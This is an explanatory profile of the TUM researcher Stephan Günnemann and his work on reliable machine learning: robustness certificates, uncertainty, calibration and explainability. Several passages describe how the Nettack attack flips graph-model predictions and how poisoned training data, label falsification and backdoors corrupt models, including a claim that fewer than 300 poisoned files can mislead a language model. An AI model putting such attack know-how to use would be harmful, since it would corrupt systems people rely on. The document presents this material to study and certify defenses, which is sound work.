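# Stephan Günnemann on reliable and trustworthy machine learning

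## Who Stephan Günnemann is and where he has spoken

Stephan Günnemann is Professor of Data Analytics and Machine Learning at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He works on reliable AI, studying whether a machine learning system keeps giving the same output when its data contain small errors or someone has tampered with them, and how well it can estimate its own chance of being wrong. He is also a founding director of relAI, a graduate school for reliable AI in Munich, and a co-founder of Pruna AI, a company that compresses AI models to make them faster and cheaper to run.

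Günnemann received his doctorate in computer science from RWTH Aachen University in 2012. He then worked at Carnegie Mellon University until 2015, first as a postdoctoral fellow and later as a senior researcher. He has also been a visiting researcher at Simon Fraser University in Canada and a research scientist at Siemens, according to the Institute for Advanced Study at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). In 2015 he set up a research group at TUM under the German Research Foundation's Emmy Noether Program, and he has been a professor there since 2016. His work on finding clusters in networks won a best paper award in 2011 at ECML PKDD, a leading European machine learning conference. In 2018 his group won the best research paper award at KDD, a major data mining conference, for a paper that the group described in TUM's *All News* as the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs (data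 about objects and the links between them).

As of December 2026, Günnemann also heads a research group at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), according to MCML's *Research Group Stephan Günnemann*. The group has several papers due at the NeurIPS conference, which opens in Sydney on December 6. Its 2026 papers include work on robustness proofs for neural networks, attacks on large language models, and faster simulations of molecules. His current position at the Munich Data Science Institute (MDSI), TUM's central institute for data science and AI, is less clear. He signed the foreword to MDSI's *Shaping the Future with Data*, a report on the years 2021 to 2023, as executive director. In late November 2026, MDSI's homepage gave him that title only in the caption of a photograph from the institute's opening ceremony, which doesn't show that he still holds the post.

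### Learning from data, neural networks and graphs

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose a social network wants to find fake accounts. Its engineers describe each account with a few numbers, such as its age in days and the messages it sends per hour, and collect several thousand accounts that staff have already labeled fake or genuine. The formula turns an account's numbers into a score between 0 (genuine) and 1 (fake). The parameters start out random, so the scores are useless at first. A training program measures how far the scores are from the correct answers, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, and makes all these small changes. It repeats this many thousands of times.

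In symbols, if x₁ to xₙ are the examples, y₁ to yₙ the correct answers and θ the parameters of the model f, training looks for values of θ that make the average error small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ error(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The model learns what a fake account looks like from examples rather than written rules, so mistakes or forgeries in the examples can affect its behavior. A low average error also doesn't show how well the model will do on an account unlike any of the examples.

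Neural networks are one family of such formulas. A network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the weights are the parameters that training adjusts. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum and could represent only very simple patterns. The largest networks have billions of weights or more, so a person cannot tell why an input led to an output just by inspecting them.

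The network in this example looks at each account alone. But fake accounts also differ in whom they know, and that information sits in the links. A graph neural network uses both. In each layer it replaces the numbers for an object with a mixture of that object's own numbers and those of its neighbors. A common version takes the average and then applies the weights and the bend:

new numbers for v = bend(W · average over v and its neighbors)

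Here v is an object in the graph and W stands for the weights. After one layer, an account's numbers reflect its direct contacts, and after two they also reflect the contacts of those contacts.

A simple model might detect fake accounts by averaging each account's suspicion score with those of its contacts and flagging any average above 0.5. An account with a score of 0.8 and two contacts at 0.7 and 0.6 has an average of 0.7, so the model flags it. If its owner then connects it to three long-standing accounts with scores of 0.1, the average falls to 0.4 and the model classifies it as genuine, although the account itself has not changed. Real graph neural networks learn their weights and are harder to fool by hand, but they also depend on neighbors, and much of Günnemann's work starts from that dependence.

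Graphs cause difficulties that images do not. Every pixel inside an image has the same number of neighbors, but one social network account may have three contacts and another three million. Günnemann's group mentions this variation in TUM's *Machine Learning for Graphs/Networks*, along with two other obstacles: objects can depend on others many links away, and graphs are sparse, meaning that most possible links do not exist. Graph models also have many uses outside social networks. The abstract of Günnemann's *Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey chapter on how well such models withstand manipulation, gives examples from chemistry (predicting the properties of molecules), medicine (classifying cancers) and fraud detection.

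### relAI

TUM runs relAI, the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI, with Munich's other large university, Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU). The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) funds three such schools in Germany under a program that DAAD's *Information for fellows from science and industry* (2021) dated 2022 to 2027. One of the other two is in Darmstadt, and the other is in Dresden and Leipzig. The Munich team presented its school in September 2022 with two directors, Günnemann and the LMU mathematician Gitta Kutyniok, according to LMU's *Kick-off relAI* (2022). LMU's *Reliable knowledge about reliable AI* reported more than 20 partners from research and industry and named Günnemann as the school's spokesperson.

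The school formally opened in July 2023. According to TUM's release on the opening (2023), it had eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates, with 15 new master's places and 10 doctoral positions available each year. Its research covers four fields: mathematical and algorithmic foundations, medicine and healthcare, robotics and interacting systems, and algorithmic decision making. Across all four fields, TUM divided reliable AI into the issues of safety, security, privacy and responsibility. TUM did not define these issues in the release, but a vision statement for the school from MDSI, which houses the school's business office, gives examples of two: robots must not endanger life (safety), and data must stay confidential (privacy).

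In the release, Günnemann said he wanted relAI to educate AI experts, "raise Germany's international profile in this field" and strengthen Munich as a location for AI. He also said the school should draw talent from abroad so that the growing AI industry could recruit from it. Outside his quotation, TUM argues that doubts about reliability hold back the acceptance of AI in industry and society, and divides the subject into four issues. As a founding director he presumably agrees with the argument and the division, but the release doesn't attribute either to him. Because it dates from 2023, it also doesn't establish whether he still directs the school in late 2026.

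### Pruna AI and efficiency

Günnemann also has a commercial interest in how people use AI. He founded Pruna AI with Rayan Nait Mazi and two former members of his research group, Bertrand Charpentier and John Rachwan. At TUM, Günnemann, Charpentier and Rachwan had already written a 2022 paper with three others on pruning neural networks early in training. *Pruna AI secures $6.5 million to optimize machine learning models* (Charpentier and Sinig, 2024) announced a first large investment, led by the fund EQT Ventures, and introduced Günnemann as co-founder and chief strategist. *Pruna AI Open Sources Its AI Optimization Engine* (Charpentier, Rachwan and colleagues, 2025), a company post from March 2025, lists him as one of its four authors and as chief strategy officer.

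The company's software shrinks models or speeds them up. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output, and quantization stores the remaining weights with fewer digits. Compilation translates the model into instructions that suit a particular chip, and caching keeps intermediate results so that the machine doesn't have to compute them again. Charpentier and Sinig say the software can cut carbon emissions by up to 91%, which is the seller's best-case figure. The conference page for Charpentier's *20 days of compute vs 7 hours* (2026) shows that by 2026 the company also offered its own image and video models. According to TUM's one-line description of *How a Startup is making AI faster and more sustainable* (2026), the company aims to keep AI accessible to researchers and businesses, particularly in Europe.

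In March 2024 Günnemann explained on *Forschung aktuell*, a science program on the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk, how pruning and sparsification (setting many of a network's weights to zero) can greatly reduce the computing power that language models need. This account comes from MCML's summary of the broadcast, *Stephan Günnemann on How AI Can Be Made More Efficient and Sustainable* (2024). The summary emphasizes the reduction in computing power above all, though that emphasis may be MCML's rather than Günnemann's.

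He returned to the theme in *Is Sustainability A Real Thing in AI?*, an undated Pruna AI webinar with the climate specialist Léah Goldfarb. The company billed him as both its chief strategy officer and a professor of machine learning. Pruna AI makes models cheaper to run, so it gains when more businesses run them, and MCML still described him as a co-founder in October 2026. This commercial interest is relevant wherever he recommends that companies adopt AI. It matters less for his research on attacks and guarantees, most of which is older than the company and does little to advertise it.

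### His public statements

Günnemann has published a great deal for specialists but has seldom spoken to a general audience. His best-documented talks date from 2019. In TUM's *Multiple keynote talks*, he listed five keynotes for that year, from a data mining conference in May to a Google summit in Zurich in December, all on the robustness of machine learning for graphs. "The 2019 keynote" could therefore refer to any of the five. The workshop page for the September talk, GEM's *Keynote Speaker*, gives only a title and a short biography. There is more detail in the first-person abstract that Günnemann (2019) wrote for a June talk in Dortmund with the same title, *Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Models for Graphs*. In TUM's *Keynote at the leading European ML conference* (2020), he announced two more keynotes for 2020, one of them at ECML PKDD.

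Besides the Deutschlandfunk broadcast, there are other interviews and articles for a wider public. TUM interviewed him in February 2024, and MCML's *Stephan Günnemann About the Technology Behind AI* (2024) gave a short summary. Bavaria's public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), interviewed him in 2025. The German technology magazine t3n published an article in August 2026.

| Date | Statement | Kind | Whose words |
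|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Talk in Dortmund | Abstract | His own |
| September 2019 | Keynote at ECML PKDD workshop | Title and biography | Title his, biography in the third person |
| About 2020 | Report on his TUM-IAS fellowship | Research report | His group's, as "we" |
| January 2022 | Survey on graph neural networks | Book chapter | His own |
| July 2023 | Opening of relAI | Press release | Two quoted sentences |
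| September 2023 | Opening of MDSI | Press release | Three quoted sentences |
| February 2024 | TUM interview | Interview | His answers; MCML's summary is secondhand |
| March 2024 | Deutschlandfunk | Radio feature | MCML's summary |
| 2025 | BR interview | Interview | His answers, as BR edited them |
| August 2026 | t3n article | Magazine article | A journalist's selection |

The Dortmund abstract and the survey chapter are the most direct evidence of his views, because he wrote and signed them alone. He said on TUM's news page that he had written the survey himself, for young researchers and practitioners. Interviews come next, since the answers are his even if an editor has cut them. Quotations in press releases are weaker evidence, because press offices often draft or polish them. In TUM's *Fresh impetus for data science*, for example, he said that MDSI would study the foundations of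 data science and apply them to new materials and personalized medicine, which describes the institute's program as much as his own opinion. The fellowship report was written on behalf of his whole group and is undated, though the most recent award and paper beside it are from 2020. In a magazine article, a journalist chooses and frames his remarks, and an institution's summary may contain none of his wording.

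The abstract and the chapter present Günnemann's views most directly, but they are technical and narrower in scope than his other remarks. The later of the two appeared in January 2022, before chatbots made AI part of daily life for most people. His recent remarks on AI agents and the risks of AI have reached the public through editors and journalists.

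## Why he asks for guarantees, and what a guarantee covers

Günnemann's group makes its case for guarantees in *Can you trust your machine learning model?*, TUM's report on his fellowship from about 2020. The group notes that more machine learning models are being put to real use, and cites its own finding that small deliberate changes to a graph can flip a graph neural network's predictions. It concludes that in safety-critical and scientific uses, people need to know how a model behaves under the worst possible perturbation. The group writes that "one can trust the prediction" if a proof rules out every harmful perturbation of a given kind.

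The group's argument also depends on the unstated premise that a model can have good average accuracy and still have the weakness. Otherwise an ordinary test on fresh data would make a proof unnecessary.

Günnemann made a stronger demand in a keynote in Seoul in October 2019, writing on his slides that safe use of machine learning "requires correctness even in the worst-case". ICCV's *Scene Graph Representation and Learning* (2019) lists the talk. In the abstract for his Dortmund talk that June, he had given a practical reason to worry about graph models in particular: people often use them on the web, where adversaries are common.

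### What a certificate proves

Günnemann explains in *Graph Neural Networks*, his 2022 survey chapter, that attacking a model cannot establish that it is safe. If its predictions don't change, the attacker may only have searched badly. Defenses built against known attacks have a similar weakness, because someone can invent a new attack. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls the result "an endless arms race" and presents certificates as the way to end it.

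A robustness certificate is a proof about a whole set of inputs. Let G be the original graph and Φ(G) the set of altered graphs that an attacker could produce within stated limits. The model gives each class c a score f_c, and c* is the class with the highest score on G. The prediction has a certificate if

f_c*(G′) − f_c(G′) > 0 for every G′ in Φ(G) and every other class c.

The smallest value of this difference is the worst-case margin. If it is positive, c* scores higher than every other class under any attack within the limits.

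Suppose a linear model classifies an account as genuine, and that class leads by 3.0. Each attribute that an attacker alters reduces the lead by at most 0.8. After three changes the lead is still at least 3.0 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the prediction has a certificate for three changes. For four changes the lower bound is −0.2, so there is no certificate. Four changes might still fail to flip the prediction, since 0.8 is an upper limit and some attributes may matter less. To prove the model vulnerable, someone has to find four changes that do flip it.

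The calculation takes one line, while a search could take very long. If the account had 2,879 attributes, as the objects in one of the group's datasets do, there would be about four billion ways to alter three of them, and the bound covers them all without a search.

### The attack of 2018

The group became interested in proofs because of an attack it had developed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) tested the attack on two networks of scientific papers, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and one of political blogs, PolBlogs. The networks had between 1,222 and 2,810 nodes (the objects in a graph), and the models had to predict each node's class, such as a paper's topic.

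In each of five random splits of the data, the researchers picked 40 target nodes that a simplified model had classified correctly. Some were easy cases, some were borderline and the rest were chosen at random. Their program, Nettack, looked for the link or attribute it could change to hurt the target's score most, changed it, and repeated the search until it reached its limit on changes. The simplified model had no nonlinear function, so the program could calculate the effect of each possible change quickly. It also rejected suspicious changes, such as adding a word that doesn't normally occur alongside the paper's other words. The researchers then trained the real models from scratch on the altered graph.

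A standard graph convolutional network (a common type of graph neural network) classified 90% of the targets on Cora-ML correctly before the attack and 1% afterward. The share fell from 88% to 2% on Citeseer and from 93% to 6% on PolBlogs. When the program could alter only five of the target's neighbors, and not the target itself, the share fell to 67% on Cora-ML but only to 86% on PolBlogs. An attacker who knew just a tenth of the graph could still do considerable damage.

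The attacker could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two. A paper with three links could therefore undergo five changes, which is few for the whole graph but enough to replace the paper's entire neighborhood. In a stricter test in Günnemann's chapter, the attacker could make only half as many changes as the target had links, and nearly every prediction still flipped. Each target also had its own altered graph, so the 1% doesn't measure accuracy across a whole network under a single attack. When the group later altered 5% of the links in one graph to harm as many predictions as possible, accuracy fell by about 6 to 16 percentage points. On Citeseer, that made the graph models worse than a simple model that ignored the links.

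The 2018 experiment also included a cruder attack that linked the target to random nodes of other classes. It left 61% of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified, against 1% for Nettack. Random errors therefore do much less harm than deliberate ones, and the case for worst-case guarantees is strongest where someone has a motive to cheat. Günnemann wants to extend that case to science, where "nature itself might be the adversary", and mentions networks of interacting genes that contain spurious links. His example shows that errors occur, but not that they fall in the most damaging places. A scientist may thus need less than a worst-case proof, though such a proof holds however the errors arose.

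### The two certificates of 2019

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the first certificate for a graph neural network. It covers changes to node attributes, which here record whether a given word appears in a paper. The attacker may make up to Q changes across the target node and all nodes within two links of it, and may alter at most 1% of any one node's attributes. For a single Cora-ML node with Q = 12, there are more than 10³² possible combinations of changes.

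The difficulty is that a neural network isn't linear, because each unit's output follows a line with a bend at zero. Zügner and Günnemann first calculate the lowest and highest input that each unit could receive under any permitted change. Where that range includes zero, they replace the bent line with the triangle that encloses it. For a unit whose input can lie between −1 and 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 1, but the triangle allows any output from 1 to 1.5. They also let each attribute take any value between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1.

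The relaxed problem includes every real perturbation and many impossible ones, so its smallest margin can't be higher than the true one. If the relaxed margin is positive, the true margin must be positive too. The relaxation also turns the task into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In practice the researchers don't need to solve it, because every linear program has a companion problem called its dual. Any valid solution of the dual gives a number no higher than the original problem's minimum, so one quick calculation gives a safe, if slightly pessimistic, bound.

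If the bound is negative, the prediction may or may not be robust. The researchers then try to construct a real set of changes that flips the prediction. At any given Q, at most 30% of the nodes in their tests had neither a certificate nor a successful attack. Others have since looked for better bounds. For example, *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses a different way of tracking the range of values through the network.

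The bound can also improve the model. Zügner and Günnemann added a penalty to training that applies whenever a node's bound falls below a chosen level. The results for 12 changes were:

| Dataset | Nodes with a certificate, ordinary training | Nodes with a certificate, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
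| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The accuracy figures are for nodes whose labels the model had not seen. On Citeseer, two models with almost the same accuracy differed more than fourfold in how many of their predictions had a certificate. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference, and that was the missing premise in the group's argument. The improvement came with little loss of accuracy, although on PubMed accuracy on the labeled nodes fell from 99% to 90%. Zügner and Günnemann overstated the robustness of the robust Citeseer model when they wrote that an attack with up to 12 changes "cannot do any harm" to it, because by their own figures 24% of its nodes had no certificate.

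Later in 2019, Bojchevski and Günnemann published the first certificate for changes to the links. It applies to models that spread information by PageRank, a method that weights each node by how often a random walker would visit it. An attacker who adds or removes links changes the walker's possible routes. Günnemann explains in *Graph Neural Networks* that one can treat this as a Markov decision process, a well-studied problem of making the best choice at each step. If the only limit is on the number of changes at each node, the method finds the exact worst case in a time that grows manageably with the size of the graph, so no predictions are left undecided. But the proof depends on the PageRank design, so it does not apply to the graph convolutional networks of the other 2019 paper. Günnemann expects that most new types of graph model will need a new technique.

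### Poisoned training data

Both 2019 certificates apply to a trained model whose input someone alters. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the data before training. According to MCML's *Stephan Günnemann Featured in t3n on Data Poisoning and AI Security* (2026), Günnemann told the magazine that people could use data poisoning to gain political influence or economic advantage. The summary does not quote him. It also mentions that recommendation services are a possible target and that such attacks are hard to detect, but it attributes these points to the article, not to him.

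Anand (2026) writes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that an attacker can mislead a large language model with fewer than 300 poisoned files.

In his chapter, Günnemann reports that the weights a model learned from a graph his group had poisoned performed badly even on the clean graph. Weights learned from the clean graph worked almost as well on the poisoned graph as on the clean one. The poisoning had damaged the learned weights, so cleaning the data afterward would not have repaired the model.

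This makes a proof much harder. If D is the training data and θ(D) the weights that training produces from it, the certificate must show that

f_c*(x; θ(D′)) − f_c(x; θ(D′)) > 0 for every D′ in Φ(D) and every other class c,

where x is the case that the model has to classify. Every permitted change to the data leads to a different model, and nobody can train them all. In 2022 Günnemann wrote that every existing certificate for graph neural networks still assumed a finished model.

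His group has worked on this gap since then. TUM lists a certificate against poisoning and backdoors that won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears in its input. MCML lists several follow-up papers, including *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, which Sabanayagam, Gosch, Günnemann and Ghoshdastidar presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. In label poisoning, the attacker falsifies only the labels of the training examples, for instance by marking fake accounts as genuine.

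Their method relies on the neural tangent kernel, a formula that describes how training shapes a very wide neural network. They use it to calculate the effect of changed labels without retraining, and a standard solver then finds the worst choice of labels. For each prediction, the method gives a definite yes or no on whether the attacker could change it. They found that robustness fell as the attacker changed more labels, but leveled off over a middle range. The guarantee holds only for sufficiently wide networks, because the formula is exact only for infinite width. The solver's computation can also grow exponentially with the number of labels, so the method suits small training sets.

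A 2026 paper by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues also covers partition aggregation, a simpler defense. Suppose engineers use a fixed rule to divide their training examples into 25 separate groups, train one model on each group and let the models vote. If 19 models vote "fake" and 6 vote "genuine", the lead is 13. One false label can affect only one model, and one changed vote reduces the lead by 2. Six false labels would still leave a lead of at least 1, so the verdict is certified against up to six false labels. The drawback is that each model learns from only 4% of the data.

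### Where the guarantees stop

A certificate holds only for the changes that its designers specified in advance. The 2019 attribute certificate doesn't cover new links, and neither of that year's certificates covers an attacker who registers new fake accounts. Günnemann accepts this and writes that robustness "always links to a specific perturbation set". He recommends sets that reflect how hard each change is for an attacker, since changing an attribute may be easy and creating a link hard. He also wants researchers to report results for several budgets, including ones at which the model fails. In experiments, training against attribute changes also made models more robust to changed links, but no proof covers this. Someone still has to judge what attackers can do, and a certificate can't correct a mistake in that judgment.

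The set of changes a guarantee covers should be limited, because after enough changes an account really is a different account, and the prediction ought to change. A model that called every account genuine would be perfectly robust, but useless because it would never detect a fake one.

The same example shows that a stable prediction can be wrong. On his Seoul slides, Günnemann demanded correctness in the worst case, but he defined a certificate as a guarantee that the predicted class does not change, which is a weaker property. By the group's own figures, counting labeled and unlabeled nodes together, the robust Citeseer model had certificates for 76% of nodes but classified only about 71% of nodes correctly. So at least about 5% of nodes had a certificate for a wrong answer. Günnemann calls such cases "very reliably misclassified". The fellowship report's claim that one can trust a certified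 prediction is therefore too strong.

His remedy is to count a prediction as a success only if it is both certified and correct. No permitted attack can push the model's accuracy on that test data below the resulting certified accuracy. This works for comparing models, because researchers know the right answers in a test set. A doctor with a new patient doesn't know the right answer, and a certificate shows only that small errors in the data would not have changed the prediction. The doctor needs an uncertainty estimate to judge whether the prediction is likely to be right.

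Size is the hardest limit. The 2019 attribute certificate covered networks with one hidden layer of 32 units, far smaller than a large language model, on graphs of up to 19,717 nodes. The group mainly addresses this with randomized smoothing, which requires no knowledge of a model's inner workings. The user makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the majority prediction. Two similar inputs produce largely the same random copies, so a small change can't overturn a clear majority. The guarantee applies to the majority prediction, not to the original model. In an example in Günnemann's chapter, each majority prediction uses 10,000 random graphs, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

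A graph model that answers in a fraction of a millisecond can complete 10,000 runs in under ten seconds. A language model that took one second per answer would need almost three hours. Its answers are also free text, so there is often no fixed list of classes to vote on. It is also hard to list in advance all the ways someone might reword a request. Partition aggregation would require a developer to train dozens of language models instead of one. The group also studies attacks on language models, which can expose a weakness but cannot prove that none remains.

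## When a model should admit doubt and when it should explain itself

Günnemann's group studies uncertainty estimates as well as robustness. The group writes in TUM's report on his fellowship that how much autonomy people can give AI systems in robotics, finance and medicine depends heavily on trust. A system therefore has to estimate how uncertain its predictions are, so it can inform people, adapt to new situations and "refrain from taking decisions in unknown or unsafe conditions".

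An uncertainty estimate can show that conditions are unknown, but whether they are unsafe also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, which people have to judge.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Researchers distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation*, epistemic uncertainty is greatest where a model has seen no data.

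Suppose a model gives each of two patients a 50% chance of having an infection. Its training data included 98 patients much like the first, and half of them had the infection. The data included nobody like the second. The bare figure of 50% hides this difference, but a model can preserve it with a count for each outcome, starting at 1. If a and b are the two counts, the estimated chance p and its standard deviation s are

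p = a / (a + b)  and  s = √( p(1 − p) / (a + b + 1) ).

For the first patient, both counts are 50, so the estimate is 50% give or take 5 points. For the second, both counts are 1, so the estimate is 50% give or take 29 points, which amounts to having no information. More training cases would help with the second patient but would do little for the first, who needs another lab test.

### Calibration and referral

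An uncertainty estimate is useful only if people can take its numbers at face value. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

P(prediction is correct | stated confidence is c) = c.

Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence and gets 75 right. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a model that was right 90% of the time would usually get between 84 and 96 right. If the model also made 100 diagnoses with 60% confidence and got 60 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be zero for that group, and the average gap across both groups would be 7.5 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

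Now suppose a hospital lets the model decide clear cases and refers doubtful ones to a doctor. A wrong diagnosis costs as much as five referrals, and the doctor gets the referred cases right. The model should then decide alone only if

5 × (chance of error) < 1,

so its confidence must be above 80%. The 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence pass this test. The hospital expects 10 errors, which would cost as much as 50 referrals and so be cheaper than referring all 100 patients. But the model makes 25 errors, at the cost of 125 referrals, and the hospital would have done better to refer everyone.

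Calibration would correct that decision, but it wouldn't identify the 25 errors. Once the hospital lowers the stated confidence to 75%, all 100 patients go to the doctor, including the 75 whose diagnoses were right. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) stress in *Task-Aware Calibration*, which Günnemann co-wrote, that calibration improves decisions on average but does not help to separate individual right answers from wrong ones. In an extreme case, a model could give every patient a 10% chance of a disease that 10% of patients have. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to refer.

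A referral system therefore also needs a model whose confidence is lower when it is wrong than when it is right. In a workshop talk on AI in medicine, Florian Buettner warned that confidently misclassifying a malignant lesion can delay or misdirect treatment. He asked for confidence estimates that are reliable for individual predictions, which calibration alone cannot provide.

The word "calibration" comes from research papers that Günnemann wrote with members of his group, and does not appear in his 2024 interview with TUM or in the group's fellowship report. The group's public claim is only that a system should hold back when it is uncertain, and the referral rule above is one way to do that.

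### Predicting irregular events

The fellowship report illustrates the claim with a method from *Uncertainty on Asynchronous Time Event Prediction* (Biloš, Charpentier and Günnemann, 2019). The method predicts the next event in a sequence with irregular gaps, such as a patient's medical history or the signals from a car. The most likely next event can change even while nothing happens. If a car is approaching another from behind, the driver will probably overtake in the next moment. If nothing happens for a while, braking becomes more likely, and after a longer wait, a collision becomes more likely.

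A neural network reads the past events and produces a count for each type of event, like the counts for the two patients, except that these vary with time. In one of the two versions, the count α for event type c at time τ after the last event is

log α_c(τ) = Σⱼ wⱼ · N(τ; τⱼ, σⱼ),

where each N is a bell curve centered on a time τⱼ with width σⱼ, and wⱼ is its weight. The network learns to place the curves at times for which it has seen examples. Far from all of them the sum is close to zero, so every count returns to 1 and the model is back in the position it was in with the second patient. A penalty during training discourages confidence at times without data.

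Biloš and his co-authors compared this version with two earlier neural network methods on four datasets. The table shows how often each method predicted the right type of event, given when it occurred.

| Data | Events | New method | Better of the two earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from a car | about 4,000 | 91% | 86% |
| Artificial network | 10,000 | 70% | 59% |
| Appliances in a smart home | over 1,000 | 52% | 47% |
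| Rewards on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | over 480,000 | 52% | 51% |

In its summary, the group says the method clearly outperformed earlier ones. This is fair for the first three datasets, but the gain on the largest was about one point. On the artificial data, a standard network that also received the time of the next event reached 66%.

In another experiment, Biloš and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates by changing the times of 10% of the events and checking whether they could detect the changed events from the model's uncertainty. The version with counts did particularly well, especially when they used the counts rather than the predicted probabilities. This is good evidence that the counts respond to unfamiliar situations, but not that the model is calibrated, because they did not compare its stated confidence with its success rate.

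### Calibrating a language model

Calibration is harder for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Tomov and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating a model's confidence in what an answer means for a particular task. They ask the model the same question 20 times and translate each reply into a simple form, such as a rating from 1 to 5. They treat the share of replies with each rating as the model's confidence in that rating, then adjust these shares with a small correction formula fitted on questions with known answers.

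The last step is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss. Suppose after correction a rating of 5 has a 40% chance of being right, 4 has 35% and 3 has 25%. If the loss is the distance from the right rating, answering 5 gives an expected loss of 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85. Answering 4 gives 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65, so 4 is the better answer even though 5 is the most likely. Tomov and his co-authors prove that no other rule that uses only the model's shares has a lower average loss if the correction is perfect.

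They tested four open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven datasets. These included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and When2Call, in which the model has to decide whether to use a software tool, ask for more information or decline. The table gives the models' accuracy when they applied the same decision rule to uncorrected and corrected shares.

| Model | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, corrected | When2Call, uncorrected | When2Call, corrected |
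|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65% | 67% | 51% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 90% | 69% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78% | 83% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78% | 88% | 75% | 79% |

The corrected models had an advantage because the formula was trained on correct answers that the uncorrected models never received. The researchers acknowledge that on these two tests, the method amounts to training a small classifier on the model's replies. To do the same, a hospital would need its own cases with known diagnoses and a new correction for each task.

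The result most relevant to when a model should decline to answer comes from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point and declining scored 0, so answering raised the expected score only if the model had more than a 25% chance of being right. Before correction, all four models scored below zero. Afterward, three of them declined every question and scored 0, while Qwen 3 30B scored 0.03. Declining was the better policy for the three weak models, but a user would get no answers from them. Calibration can show that a model isn't good enough for a task, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

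Asking a model the same question many times also gives a direct measure of doubt, which Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) develop further in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*. If the question has one right answer and the most common reply appears 12 times in 20, at least 8 replies must be wrong. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the replies are right, because a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

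### When Günnemann wants an explanation

A doctor can't learn from a confidence score, even a well-calibrated one, why a model made its prediction. When TUM asked Günnemann in February 2024 whether people need to know how AI reaches its decisions, he replied that people are black boxes too, since they often can't fully explain their own decisions. He said that "explainable really means understandable for a person", and he doubted that a person always needs to understand an algorithm, adding that people lack the expertise for some tasks.

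The comparison with people is a fair objection to holding machines to a standard that doctors do not meet. But a patient can question a doctor, get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere, and hold the doctor responsible. If 50 hospitals use the same model, it may make the same mistake at all of them.

Günnemann saw little need to retrace how an algorithm designs a drug with certain properties, but he said that in clinical practice it is important to know how an algorithm arrives at a diagnosis. He did not state a general rule for when an explanation is needed. One interpretation is that an explanation matters less when people can check the result independently. Researchers can test a drug in laboratories and clinical trials however it was designed, whereas a doctor often has to act on a diagnosis before anyone can confirm it. On this reading, a diagnosis that a quick biopsy could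 settle would need less explanation.

The philosopher Alex John London defends a similar priority in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), concluding that careful evidence of a model's accuracy on a well-defined task matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilizes mood. Medicine has also adopted treatments because of plausible theories that turned out to be false. His argument supports Günnemann's view of drugs but weakens Günnemann's contrast with diagnosis. A hospital can test a diagnostic model on thousands of patients much as it would test a drug, although neither test can establish what is true of the next patient.

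Such tests can miss a dangerous fault, as Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the treatment saved many of them. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients at risk. Yet the rule would have improved the model's score on past records, and the model's confidence could even have been well calibrated on them. Researchers found the fault because they could read the rule. An independent check can therefore replace an explanation only if it reflects how people will use the model.

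The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a stricter conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Many explanation methods approximate a complex model with a simpler one. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%. If they agreed in every case, nobody would need the complex model. Rudin recommends models that people can understand without a separate explanation, and argues that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age or medical history. Günnemann's demand to know how an algorithm reached a diagnosis supports this recommendation, because an explanation added afterward may not describe what the algorithm did. Rudin's argument is harder to apply to scans, where a single pixel means little by itself.

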